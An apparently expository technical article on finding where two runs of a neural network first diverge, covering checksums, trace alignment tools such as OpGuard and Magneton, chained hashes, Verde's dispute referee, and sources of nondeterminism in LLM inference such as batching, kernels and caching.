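Zhou and colleagues tested how many rows of a tensor they had to corrupt before its checksum changed. They compared XOR with the sum and the standard deviation. The corruptions included overwriting all or part of a row, adding small noise, and circular shifts, which move every number along and wrap the last ones around to the front. The tensors held random values in FP32, bfloat16 or FP16, drawn from normal, uniform, positive normal or exponential distributions.

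XOR changed after one or two corrupted rows in every setting. Zhou and colleagues report that the numeric summaries often needed tens to hundreds of rows, although the searches in their plots stopped at 60. They attribute this to cancellation, particularly in 16-bit formats. By default, PyTorch returns the sum of a bfloat16 tensor in bfloat16, so a sum between 512 and 1,024 can only change in steps of 4. If the test used that sum, much of the insensitivity came from rounding the checksum, and the result would be weak evidence about DebugMode's 64-bit norm, which the test did not include.

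The result for circular shifts is odd, because a shift only reorders the numbers. In a 16-bit format, shifting by one place moves every number into the other half of a 4-byte word, which would usually change the checksum. In FP32, each number fills a whole word, so shifting by any number of places can't change the checksum. The FP32 claim is therefore hard to reconcile with the formula unless the shift also altered some values.

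Elsewhere in the same appendix, Zhou and colleagues state plainly that XOR misses pure reorderings and corruptions that cancel. They met the second problem once, with a model that had two identical embedding tables, so that the tables' contributions to the checksum canceled. They accept these gaps for three reasons:

- The faults they look for, such as corrupted values, stale reads and missed writes, usually change bytes in ways that do not cancel.
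- The trace also records shape, data type, device and position in the model, so the checksum isn't the only evidence.
- XOR costs about as much as an ordinary sum, and a slower hash would force them to check fewer operations or disturb the run more.

The overhead argument is the most convincing. The recorded shape and data type don't reveal two swapped rows, since the swap changes neither. Reordering faults occur in practice, and one of the 20 production faults in the paper was a missing transposition. OpGuard still found a difference in the recomputed activations, as expected, since later arithmetic used numbers from the wrong places. If engineers suspect a reordering, they can rerun that part of the model with full tensors or a stronger checksum, but Zhou and colleagues never needed to. XOR also located the production faults more precisely than a sum did.

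### The chance of a miss

Suppose a fault replaces part of a tensor with random bits. Let D be the XOR of all the differences between the old words and the new ones. The checksum stays the same only if D is zero. If at least one difference is a uniformly random 32-bit word, independent of the others, D is equally likely to be any of the 2³² possible words, so the chance of a miss is 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. Zhou and colleagues saw no collisions of this kind in millions of trials.

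When a checksum misses a difference, a later checksum usually catches it, because the next operation works on the differing numbers and produces a different tensor. In the toy traces, missing the difference at step 3 would move the reported onset to step 4. The input checksum at step 4 would also match, because it applies the same formula to the tensor that step 3 produced. The trace would then show equal inputs and unequal outputs at step 4, which could lead an engineer to blame an operation that worked correctly.

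The delay can be longer for reorderings. If a kernel swaps the rows of two tokens, a feed-forward block that processes each row separately will produce the right rows in the wrong order, and the XOR checksums will match at every operation inside it. The checksums first differ when the model adds the result to activations that are still in the right order.

A checksum can also be weaker than its number of bits implies. `torch.hash_tensor` returns 64 bits, but converting a 16-bit number to 64 bits adds no information. For a bfloat16 tensor of a given size with no zeros or extremely small numbers, the hash can take only 65,536 values, so the chance of missing a random change is about 1 in 65,536 rather than 1 in 2⁶⁴.

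The random-bits estimate fits a faulty chip or a stray write better than it fits rounding. A change in reduction order typically moves an affected number to one of its neighbors, and such a step always flips the last bit. If the last bit was 0, a step up flips only that bit. If the number ended in 01, the step flips two bits, and if it ended in 011, three. With random final digits, these cases have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on, and steps down follow the same pattern. Two such changes in the same part of a word cancel if they flip the same number of bits, which has the probability

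```
1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3
```

For example, if one element goes from 256 to 258 and another from 512 to 516, `torch.hash_tensor` gives the same result as before. If k one-step changes share a place in the word, XOR always detects them when k is odd and misses them with probability 1/(k + 1) when k is even. That probability is 1/3 for two changes, about 9 percent for ten and about 1 percent for a hundred. For OpGuard in a 16-bit format, the chance of missing two such changes at random positions is 1/6, because half the time they fall in different halves of a word, where XOR can't cancel them. These odds are much worse than 1 in 4.3 billion, and they apply to the small rounding differences that many comparisons of inference runs are meant to find.

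Random multipliers avoid this problem. The relevant proof is in *nearly double the ph bits with one more clmul*, a 2020 post on hash design that calls the pieces of data "chunks".

If two tensors differ in at least one chunk, their checksums can agree only if the mixed versions of that chunk differ by exactly the amount needed to cancel the combined effect of all the others. Even if an adversary fixes that combined effect, suitable random mixing into w bits keeps the probability of a match to at most 2⁻ʷ. This bound holds for any two different inputs, including swapped rows and one-step changes, as long as the random numbers don't depend on the data.

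These estimates don't apply to someone who knows the checksum and wants to hide a change. With plain XOR, they can alter one word and make the same bit flips in another. CRC and FNV-1a take a little more arithmetic to defeat. FNV is explicitly a non-cryptographic hash (Fowler, Noll and colleagues, 2026, *The FNV Non-Cryptographic Hash Algorithm*). Random multipliers protect a trace only while they stay secret. If the person who ran the model has a reason to cheat, the trace needs a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, despite the extra computation.

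For ordinary debugging, a good combination is an order-sensitive hash of every full tensor, to find where the runs first diverge, and a 64-bit norm, to show roughly how large the difference is. DebugMode accepts a list of checksums, so an engineer can record its norm and its XOR hash together. That pair detects most of what either one misses alone, but it still misses a reordering, or one number rising from 256 to 258 while another falls from 258 to 256.

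## How are two traces matched and the first difference found?

If two runs use the same program, settings and input shapes, their traces list the same operations in the same order. A script can then compare the lists entry by entry and stop at the first pair of unequal checksums. PyTorch's `check_hash_mismatches` pairs entries by position.

This stops working when one program reorders or combines operations. In many language models, the feed-forward part of a block, with the normalization before it, has six operations. The model normalizes the input, multiplies the result by two weight matrices called "gate" and "up", applies a function called SiLU to the gate result, multiplies the two results element by element, and multiplies the product by a third matrix called "down". Suppose the candidate program computes "up" before "gate" and uses one fused kernel for SiLU and the product. Suppose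 also that the fused kernel rounds in the same places as the separate kernels, so every tensor that exists in both runs is bitwise identical. With invented checksums, the traces are:

| Position | Reference operation | Checksum | Candidate operation | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normalize | 41 | normalize | 41 |
| 2 | gate | 17 | up | 23 |
| 3 | up | 23 | gate | 17 |
| 4 | SiLU | 12 | SiLU and product | 35 |
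| 5 | product | 35 | down | 58 |
| 6 | down | 58 | none | none |

Only position 1 matches, although nothing went wrong in either run. If the log gives the two matrix multiplications at position 2 the same name and shape, the comparison will report a first divergence there, and the engineer will look for a fault in a correct operation. A tool therefore has to align the traces, pairing each operation with its counterpart in the other trace, before it compares checksums.

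### Where OpGuard compares

Zhou and colleagues designed OpGuard to align traces from programs that differ in this way. They tested it on training runs, but the matching algorithm needs only two ordered logs.

OpGuard reduces the problem by recording only at boundaries, which are the inputs and outputs of model-level operators such as a linear layer, a normalization or an attention block. Zhou and colleagues chose this level because every correct implementation of the model should produce these tensors and pass them on. In the example, the output of "down" qualifies, but the output of SiLU doesn't because the candidate run never writes it to memory.

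OpGuard finds the boundaries in a short trial called preflight. It runs each program for a few steps in eager mode and records both the Python calls and the GPU kernels they launch. For each operation that produces a tensor, it searches the call stack, skips functions from compilers and vendor libraries, and keeps the nearest operator in the user's own code. The full run then computes checksums only around these operators. In eight training pipelines, OpGuard's boundaries contained at least 95 percent of the GPU kernels. Hand-chosen boundaries covered 33 percent of the kernels in one pipeline and 45 percent in another.

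Each GPU writes its own log. OpGuard sorts each GPU's entries by that GPU's clock and uses the launch times in Python to order entries from different GPUs. Small clock differences can put a few nearly simultaneous entries in the wrong order, so even two runs of the same program may need alignment.

### OpGuard's matcher

Two entries can form a pair only if they have the same boundary identifier, tensor shape, data type and GPU number. Their checksums can differ, because otherwise the operation where the runs diverge could never have a counterpart. If entry A comes before entry B in one trace, A's counterpart must also come before B's in the other. Entries without a counterpart become gaps.

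The matcher first looks for anchors. An anchor is a boundary that appears in both logs, in the same relative order, and has a name and tensor details that distinguish it from everything nearby. It need not be unique in the whole log, since a model with 36 identical blocks repeats the same operations in each one. The anchors divide both logs into short windows, which makes the matcher less likely to pair a repeated operation with one from the wrong block.

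Inside each window, OpGuard uses dynamic programming, which builds the best alignment of a long stretch from the best alignments of shorter ones. Let D[u, v] be the best score for the first u entries of one window and the first v entries of the other:

```
D[u, v] = the largest of
    D[u−1, v−1] + score(u, v)    pair entry u with entry v
    D[u−1, v]   + gap            leave entry u unmatched
    D[u, v−1]   + gap            leave entry v unmatched

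computed only where |u − v| ≤ b
```

The score is positive for a permitted pair whose entries are close in time and position, and the gap value is a penalty. Once the table is full, OpGuard works backward from the last cell to recover the choices that gave the best total. Zhou and colleagues give no numbers for the score, the gap or b. With a score of 2 per pair and a penalty of 1 per gap, the best alignment of the six-operation example has three pairs and five gaps, for a total of 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. It pairs "normalize", "down" and either "gate" or "up", but not both, because the "gate" and "up" pairs would cross.

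The limit b keeps the search in a narrow band, which assumes that matching entries are rarely far apart. For two windows of 484 entries each, the full table has 234,256 cells, but a band with b = 20 has fewer than 20,000.

A rescue pass then looks for matching entries that the windows separated. For example, one run may have logged a repeated reduction slightly earlier, on the other side of an anchor. The pass searches nearby unmatched entries and adds a pair only if it fits the order of the existing pairs.

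Finally, OpGuard compares the checksums of each pair in order from the start. The first pair whose checksums differ is the first divergence, and the pairs before it form the identical prefix. OpGuard confirms a suspected mismatch by comparing the two tensors byte by byte.

Zhou and colleagues describe everything before the first reported divergence as bitwise identical, which is slightly too strong because the walk skips unmatched entries. In their example, a mixture-of-experts block sends tokens to experts, normalizes activations, runs the experts' matrix multiplications and combines the results. One of the two runs swaps the order of the normalization and the matrix multiplications, which leaves the matrix multiplications unmatched. The matcher then reports the first divergence at the combining step, and it would do so even if the difference began in the matrix multiplications. The input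 checksums of the combining step would show whether the difference arose earlier, possibly in an unmatched operation.

Zhou and colleagues tested the matcher on nine pairs of training traces, three from production and six from open-source projects, in which they knew where the first difference should be. It found the expected operation in all nine. Before that operation, the longer trace had at most 4.8 percent more entries than the shorter one. The largest share of unmatched entries was 7.43 percent, in the only pair from two different training systems. The share was below 2.4 percent in seven pairs, and the median was zero, so at least five pairs had no unmatched entries. This is good evidence that the matcher works across versions or settings of one program, but little evidence that it works across different programs, because only one pair tested that.

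The hardest windows came from open-source code, where the largest had 390 and 484 entries, compared with 54 to 103 in the production traces. Zhou and colleagues explain that production code has many custom kernels whose distinctive names make good anchors, while open-source traces contain long runs of generic operations such as copies and shape changes.

### Matching by name

*TTrace* gives every tensor an identifier made from the training iteration, the batch index, the kind of tensor and the name of its module. It matches tensors that have the same identifier in both traces, so matching doesn't depend on the order of operations. No identifier may occur twice in one trace.

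The reference run uses one device, while the candidate run may spread the model over many, which changes the names. Under pipeline parallelism, each device holds some of the layers and numbers its own from 0. Suppose two devices take turns holding groups of two layers, so that the first device has layers 0, 1, 4 and 5 of the model. To recover the original number, TTrace needs a rule like this one, with every count starting at 0:

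```
layer = (group × number of devices + device) × layers per group + local layer
      = (1 × 2 + 0) × 2 + 0
      = 4
```

Layer 0 in the first device's second group is therefore layer 4 of the model.

A single tensor can also be split across devices. The user writes a short annotation giving the dimension along which each tensor is split, and TTrace uses it to work out which slice of the full tensor each piece contains. It then reassembles the tensor and compares it with the one from the single-device run. It also checks that the pieces cover the full tensor without overlapping, and that copies meant to be identical do match. The check on copies can find a fault without the reference run. For example, if the program skips adding up gradients across devices, copies of a gradient that should be identical will differ.

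Splitting a tensor usually changes the reduction order, so TTrace compares the merged tensors with a tolerance. It can also overwrite the inputs of every module in both runs with the same generated numbers. Errors then can't spread between modules, and only the faulty module shows a large difference. All of this requires corresponding modules to have the same names, which two independently written programs often don't.

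### Matching by content

*Magneton* (Pan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) matches operations across programs that share neither names nor structure. It looks for wasted energy, so it has to identify which parts of two programs do the same job. For example, one program might compute an attention layer's queries, keys and values with three matrix multiplications, while another uses one large multiplication and splits the result.

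Magneton first looks for tensors with the same content. Comparing them element by element fails if one program stores attention data by head and the other by token, so Magneton compares their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Transposing a matrix or reordering its rows or columns doesn't change its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has singular values 4 and 3, and swapping the rows leaves them the same. For a tensor with more than two dimensions, Magneton groups the dimensions into rows and columns in every possible way and compares the singular values of the resulting matrices, within a tolerance.

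As the example shows, tensors with equal singular values can still differ, so Magneton also requires matches to fit the structure of both computations. It looks for operations that every path from input to output passes through, and uses matching tensors at these points to cut both graphs into corresponding parts. It then repeats the process inside each part.

Pan and colleagues tested this on inference. For GPT-2, the graph had 757 operations in vLLM and 408 in Hugging Face Transformers, another model library. Magneton found 71 pairs of equivalent parts in 167 milliseconds, with an average of 8.2 operations per part. They also measured how well singular values alone identify matching activations. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1, was 1.0 for GPT-2 but 0.87 for Llama-3-8B.

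Pan and colleagues suggest that the same approach could locate numerical faults, but they haven't tested it for that. A fault that swaps two rows leaves the singular values unchanged, so Magneton could accept the faulty tensor as a match. And because Magneton cuts only at matching tensors, it could narrow a fault down to the stretch between two matches but no further.

### Why binary search can give the wrong answer

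Once the traces are aligned, a computer can compare all the checksums almost instantly. Comparisons are slow only in some settings, such as TensorRT, where the engineer may have to rebuild and rerun the model to expose a tensor. The engineer might then use binary search to reduce the number of reruns. This means comparing the middle operation, continuing in the later half if it matches and in the earlier half if it doesn't, and repeating until one operation is left.

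Binary search works only if every operation after the first divergence also differs, but two runs can differ and then agree again. Rounding can remove a difference, and so can clipping. With a maximum of 10, for example, both 12 and 15 become 10. Greedy decoding can also remove a difference, because argmax keeps only the position of the largest logit. If both runs choose the same token, the next forward pass starts with identical tensors, but the runs can differ again when attention reads differing values from the KV cache.

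*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a GPU kernel, written by an AI system, in which a loop ended one step early and added up only half of the numbers it should have. On the benchmark's random inputs, the sums were well below zero, and the next operation, GELU, turns such numbers into almost exactly zero. Across 400,000 sampled outputs, the faulty and correct programs never differed by more than 0.0005, while the benchmark allowed 0.01. The paper also notes that few of the operations at the end of such programs are injective (an injective operation always gives different outputs for different inputs).

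Suppose two runs of eight operations compare as follows:

| Operation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checksums | = | ≠ | ≠ | = | = | = | ≠ | ≠ |
| Chained hashes | = | ≠ | ≠ | ≠ | ≠ | ≠ | ≠ | ≠ |

With separate checksums, binary search compares operations 4, 6 and 7 in turn and finds a mismatch only at 7. It reports 7, although the runs first diverged at 2. Operation 7 may have worked correctly, because transformer blocks add earlier activations back in at later points, so it could have received the differing output of operation 2 directly.

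The engineer can avoid blaming a correct operation by comparing, at each point, every tensor that later operations still need. If all of these tensors agree at one point and some disagree at a later one, an operation in between must have turned equal inputs into unequal outputs. Binary search will find such an operation, though it may not be the earliest one.

### Chained hashes

A chained hash makes binary search reliable. Each link in the chain is a hash of the previous link together with the current trace entry:

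```
link[0] = a fixed starting value
link[i] = H(link[i−1] followed by entry[i])
```

After one entry differs, all later links differ too, as in the last row of the table. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) proves this for audit logs. Suppose two chains agree at some link even though an earlier entry differed. At or before that link, there is a last step at which H received different inputs in the two runs. The chains agree from that step through the link, so H gave the same output for two different inputs. This is a collision, which does not happen in practice with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. *ESSPI* (2025) relies on the same property in BitVMX, a system for settling disputes about program execution on Bitcoin.

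The Phi-2 graph in llama.cpp has 1,225 operations. The first divergence could be at any of them, or there could be none, which makes 1,226 possible results. Each comparison of links halves the possibilities. Eleven comparisons are enough because they can distinguish 2,048 results, while ten can distinguish only 1,024. An answer of 1,000 tokens with 1,225 operations per token would need 21 comparisons.

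If a checksum misses a changed tensor, so does the chain. One additional entry from a fused or reordered operation changes every later link, so the engineer has to align the traces before building the chains. A harmless mismatch also changes every later link. If an early tensor contains unwritten padding, for example, binary search will stop there, and the engineer has to remove that entry and rebuild both chains to find anything later. The separate checksums are therefore worth keeping, and they also show where the runs agree again.

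Chaining is most useful when the traces are on different machines and sending them takes a lot of time or bandwidth, or when their owners don't trust each other. It doesn't reduce the work of recording, since every operation in both runs still needs a checksum.

### Verde's referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) uses the first divergence to settle disputes between compute providers. It comes from Gensyn, a company that works on checking computations done on other people's machines. A client gives the same job to two providers. If their results differ, at least one is wrong, and a referee who lacks the computing power to repeat the job has to find out which.

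For a training job, Verde first looks for the step where the providers diverged. Both providers send the referee hashes of model states saved during training, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers then rerun the training between the last matching state and the first differing one, saving more states. This repeats until only one step is left. With 20 saved states per round, each provider reruns less than 6 percent of the training. According to Arun and colleagues, the method extends directly to inference.

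Verde then looks for the operation. Both providers work from the client's graph and list its operations in the same fixed order, so the traces need no alignment. Each provider sends one hash per operation, which covers the operation's type and settings, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its input and output tensors. The referee checks that each list agrees with the hash that the provider sent earlier for the whole step, so a dishonest provider can't invent a new list during the dispute. The referee then finds the first operation whose hashes differ and asks both providers for its full record. What happens next depends on which part of the record differs:

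- **The operation or its connections:** the referee checks them against the client's graph.
- **An input hash:** the input came either from the model state at the start of the step or from an earlier operation on which both providers agree, so the referee can look up the correct hash there.
- **An output hash:** the referee gets the input tensors from the providers and recomputes this one operation.

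The referee has to compute part of the model only when an output is disputed. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model.

Arun and colleagues credit the idea of finding the disputed step by binary search to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who proposed it in 2013 for ordinary programs. Verde instead scans the hashes in order. Each round of the search for the training step involves fewer than 100 hashes, and sending them all at once is faster than exchanging messages for every comparison. A scan also finds the earliest difference even if the hashes agree again later.

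The referee accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If both are dishonest, it exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. The guarantee also requires honest providers to get bitwise identical tensors on different hardware, so Verde includes a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions. RepOps increased the inference time of Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 by 98 percent. The published measurements cover the speed of RepOps but not the time or cost of an actual dispute.

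*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does not require the two runs to produce identical bits. The provider divides the disputed graph into several consecutive slices, and a challenger reruns them and picks the first slice whose outputs differ by more than a preset tolerance. They repeat this on the chosen slice until one operation is left. With eight slices per round, a graph of 1,225 operations would take at most four rounds.

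## What must be held fixed for a mismatch to mean an error?

Most inference software does not fix the order of additions as Verde's RepOps does, so two correct runs can have different checksums.

A bitwise mismatch is evidence of a fault only if two correct runs would have computed the compared tensor from the same inputs, with the same arithmetic in the same order and the same rounding. The programs can otherwise differ, for example by running the "gate" and "up" multiplications in opposite orders.

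### Conditions for an inference run

The table lists what an engineer has to match between two inference runs, and what happens to the trace otherwise.

| Condition | Effect of a difference on the trace |
|---|---|
| model weights | The first operation that reads a changed weight usually gives a different output. A checksum of the weights shows the cause. |
| token IDs | The embedding lookup differs. A different number of tokens also changes the shapes of most tensors. |
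| random seed | Nothing changes under greedy decoding. With sampling, the logits match until the runs pick different tokens. |
| GPU model, kernel versions | The runs diverge at the first operation where the chip or kernel adds in another order or approximates a function differently. |
| number format | The data-type field differs, usually from the first activations onward. |
| batch size | Batched tensors have different shapes, and a request's own rows can differ once a kernel splits its sums differently. |
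| parallel layout | Splitting one multiplication over several GPUs changes how its partial sums combine. Putting whole layers on different GPUs changes nothing. |
| KV cache | Reusing cached tokens shortens the first pass and changes its shapes. A wrong cached value first has an effect in attention. |

Batching also affects the checksum itself. In a batch of eight, a checksum of the full tensor covers seven other requests, so it changes whenever their text does. The engineer has to repeat the whole batch or compute the checksum from one request's rows. The second option works because, in Cankaya's tests, the first request's results changed with the batch's shape but never with the other requests' text.

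Some of these differences are harmless. Cankaya found identical bits on an A100 under versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, but between versions 11.8 and 12.1 the activations passed between layers differed by 1 to 5 percent. An engineer could easily mistake a difference that large for a bug. The effect of batch size also varies. During generation, batches of four and five sometimes gave the same bits.

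### Server load and batch-invariant kernels

On a shared server, batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) distinguishes two properties of kernels. A kernel is run-to-run deterministic if repeating the same call gives the same bits, and batch-invariant if one request's result doesn't depend on batch size. Most inference kernels are run-to-run deterministic but not batch-invariant.

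Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. In another test, it multiplied a matrix with 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied the first row alone. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. This exaggerates the effect in a real model, because the test numbers were evenly spaced from −1,000 to 1,000, and their positive and negative products nearly canceled out.

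The order in which a GPU adds up the numbers in a row (the reduction order) can depend on how many rows it has to process. Suppose a GPU has 100 cores and has to add up rows of 4,000 numbers. With 200 rows, each core can add whole rows by itself. With one row, that would leave 99 cores idle, so a fast kernel gives each core 40 numbers and then combines the 100 partial sums.

To keep the order the same at every batch size, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three kinds of operation in a typical model that add up many numbers:

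- **Normalization:** one core always handles a whole row, even if other cores are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication:** one kernel configuration handles all shapes. This costs about 20 percent of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library.
- **Attention:** the kernel divides the cached keys and values into pieces of fixed size. For 1,000 cached tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 on one occasion and two of 500 on another. The batch-invariant kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

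The sums in attention can also change depending on how many of the tokens are already in the cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but it needs only four blocks in total if all 128 tokens arrive together. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts solves this.

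With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical, compared with 80 distinct answers before. Even after an improvement to the attention kernel, 1,000 requests in a speed test on Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26. The deterministic mode in the inference engine SGLang is based on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

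Computing in higher precision does not remove the need to hold the conditions of the two runs fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes LayerCast, a method that stores weights in 16 bits but computes in FP32. This shrinks rounding differences, but an exact checksum still detects a change in the last bit of an FP32 number.

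### Recording the conditions

An engineer can also leave the kernels alone and record what they did. Cankaya, who wants auditors to be able to check claims about AI workloads, lists five things to record:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights, in the compressed format if there is one;
- the parallel layout, separately for reading the prompt and generating the answer;
- the versions of all software, including custom kernels;
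- the batch size at each forward pass.

Only batch size changes during normal service, so the record grows by one integer per pass. If a server mixes prompts and generation in the same pass, it also has to record each request's stage and length. The list assumes that no kernel uses atomic additions, because nobody can recover their order afterward.

Cankaya tested how much this information determines by writing a CPU program that predicts a GPU's results. The program copies the way the GPU's matrix units cut off digits and the order in which each kernel adds numbers. For the exponential function, it uses a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's result for every possible 32-bit input.

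Cankaya compared six tensors from the feed-forward block of Qwen 3 4B, including the outputs of "gate", "up" and "down", and found no differences on any of four GPU models. In the attention block, all 71 million compared elements matched for a 4,000-token sequence, so the rounding was fully predictable for this model. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, non-NVIDIA chips, or some proprietary kernels that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs occasionally use for sequences under 250 tokens.

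### Fixing the shapes

In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary batching changes a model's answer. They ran each prompt ten times alongside different requests, generated 500 tokens by greedy decoding, and compared all 45 pairs of runs. The single-GPU tests covered 1,316 combinations of prompt, model, GPU type and batch size, with batches of 1 to 16.

Ordinary padding extends every request to the length of the longest one in the batch. With it, only 52.59 percent of pairs had the same text, and 35.93 percent had the same 20 highest logits at every step. These averages include batches of one, which have no other requests to change. In a separate test of Gemma 3 4B on two GPUs, text agreement fell from 72.4 percent in batches of two to 21.8 percent in batches of eight.

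Under ordinary batching, a mismatch is weak evidence of a fault. About 64 percent of pairs differed in their top logits solely because of what else was in the batch. Even if a fault always caused a mismatch, seeing a mismatch would multiply the odds of a fault by only 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

BlockLock removes this variation without new kernels. Its main version, BlockLock-Rows, keeps the batch size constant and pads each request to a fixed width, so the kernels always run on the same shapes. With this version, text and top logits agreed in 100 percent of pairs. The other requests in a batch can differ between runs as long as the batch size stays the same.

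In most tests, BlockLock-Rows added little time. It took 0.5 to 0.8 percent longer than ordinary padding in PyTorch and 5.4 to 6.9 percent longer than standard vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. But for one group of four requests from a real workload, the padding added 43.5 percent to the running time.

Qi and colleagues also found variation at batch size one, where Thinking Machines Lab's analysis would predict none. They repeated one prompt on an H100 with PyTorch's default settings, which selected an attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Under one scheduling method, three runs with the same setup gave three different answers. At step 280, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single bfloat16 step, and the top two tokens swapped places. Disabling that kernel removed the variation, but they did not establish what inside it varied. An engineer should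 therefore run the reference twice before comparing anything with it.

### Proving that the server's choices don't matter

Besides varying its batches, a server may read a long prompt in several chunks, or reuse cached keys and values from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers all these variations. For a fixed model and setup, inference is deterministic if requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling always get bitwise identical logits at corresponding positions.

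They tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition by varying the batch, varying the chunks, comparing generated tokens with the same tokens read as a prompt, and reusing the cache. The table shows how many pairs of logit vectors matched in each test. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are the attention kernels.

| Model | Engine | Batch | Chunks | Generated or read | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
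| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, default | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| Both | Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

Even with a setting called "deterministic" turned on, a mismatch may not mean an error. On Gemma, this is partly because some layers attend only to recent tokens. FA3 uses a length bound for the whole batch to decide whether it needs to mask older tokens, and that decision also changes how it divides the work. A long request can therefore change the result of a short one in the same batch.

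Qin and colleagues wrote an inference engine, Vosti, and proved that it meets the definition. Vosti chooses its kernels based on the model and setup, never the current load. For the first part of the proof, Verus, a proof checker for Rust programs, confirms that scheduling and caching always supply the right inputs. In particular, every cached key and value must equal what a fresh computation would give. For the second part, another tool uses the automatic solver Z3 to show that each kernel does the same operations in the same order for a given row, regardless of the rest of the batch.

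The proof assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the link between the proof's two parts are correct, and that the values entering attention are finite. All 5,488 test comparisons across seven models matched, which supports the proof. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but in a simulated agent workload it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' defaults. It runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models.

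With Vosti, an engineer no longer has to match batch size, chunking or cache reuse between runs. But Qin and colleagues prove only that its results are repeatable, not that the model's formulas are right. As they point out, an engine that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

### Arithmetic in which order doesn't matter

Integer addition has no rounding, so any order gives the same sum. The tritify engine, described in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026), uses this property. It converts the weights to integers once, then runs the whole model on integers, with lookup tables for functions such as the exponential. Rescaling between operations still rounds, but by the same fixed rule on every machine.

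Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 512 tokens using an Apple M3 Max and an AMD EPYC, which have different instruction sets, and the SHA-256 hashes of the logits were identical. The evidence for GPUs is limited to a single matrix multiplication that matched the CPU result. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, across three machines, and the hash at every layer matched the one from a single machine.

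An engineer can compare traces of this engine exactly across processors, thread counts and layouts. But a trace can't serve as an exact reference for the ordinary floating-point model, because the integer version computes slightly different numbers. Its top token differed from the floating-point model's at 3 of the 512 positions, and its logits differed by up to 0.21. Karim does not claim that it runs faster than ordinary inference.

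### Variation to remove and variation to keep

Fixing everything would defeat the purpose of a debugging tool, since some variation is itself a symptom. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide variation into two kinds. "Controlled" nondeterminism comes from settings that two correct runs could reasonably choose differently. OpGuard removes it by fixing:

- random seeds and the order of the data;
- the choice of library kernels, with automatic tuning switched off;
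- number formats;
- the order in which GPUs combine partial sums;
- all saved state, when a run restarts from a checkpoint.

"Residual" nondeterminism is whatever remains, and it comes from custom kernels, thread timing, or hardware. OpGuard does not try to remove it, on the principle that a correct kernel gives the same bits however the GPU schedules its threads. If timing changes the result, OpGuard reports the difference as a sign of a bug, such as a missing wait between two threads.

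That principle is stricter than ordinary numerical correctness. The kernel with atomic additions that Cankaya found would fail it, although each of its results is a valid rounding of the correct sum. An engineer might reasonably keep such a kernel for its speed. A mismatch from such a kernel shows only that the program can't reproduce its own results, and the engineer has to replace the kernel before exact comparison can find anything further downstream.

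### Can fixed settings hide the fault?

A control can remove the faulty code from the test. When Qi and colleagues disabled the cuDNN attention kernel, their runs became identical, but a service with the default settings would still use that kernel and give varying answers.

Two of OpGuard's 20 production cases came from sources of variation that are on OpGuard's own list to remove. In one, a switch for deterministic attention was off. In the other, different types of machine combined partial sums in different orders, and the training loss drifted. If engineers had fixed these settings in every test run, the traces would have matched while the production jobs continued to drift.

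Cache state carries a similar risk at inference. Zhou and colleagues traced inconsistent logits in the model Qwen2-VL to stored position data that the program did not reset between calls. Starting a fresh process for every test is a sensible way to control the cache, but it would probably hide this bug.

Faults that occur identically on every run are even harder to detect. If both runs use the same wrong formula, holding everything fixed guarantees that their traces match. The engineer has to change the suspected part and keep the rest fixed. Engineers found the missing transposition among OpGuard's production faults this way. It was in code that recomputes activations to save memory, so they compared against a run with recomputation turned off, which should have produced the same bits.

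Much of the objection no longer applies if the engineer copies settings from the failing run instead of choosing safer ones. Cankaya's record makes this possible at inference because it includes the real batch sizes and leaves the production kernels in place. If a mismatch disappears after the engineer switches one setting to its deterministic version, that setting is a good place to look for the cause.

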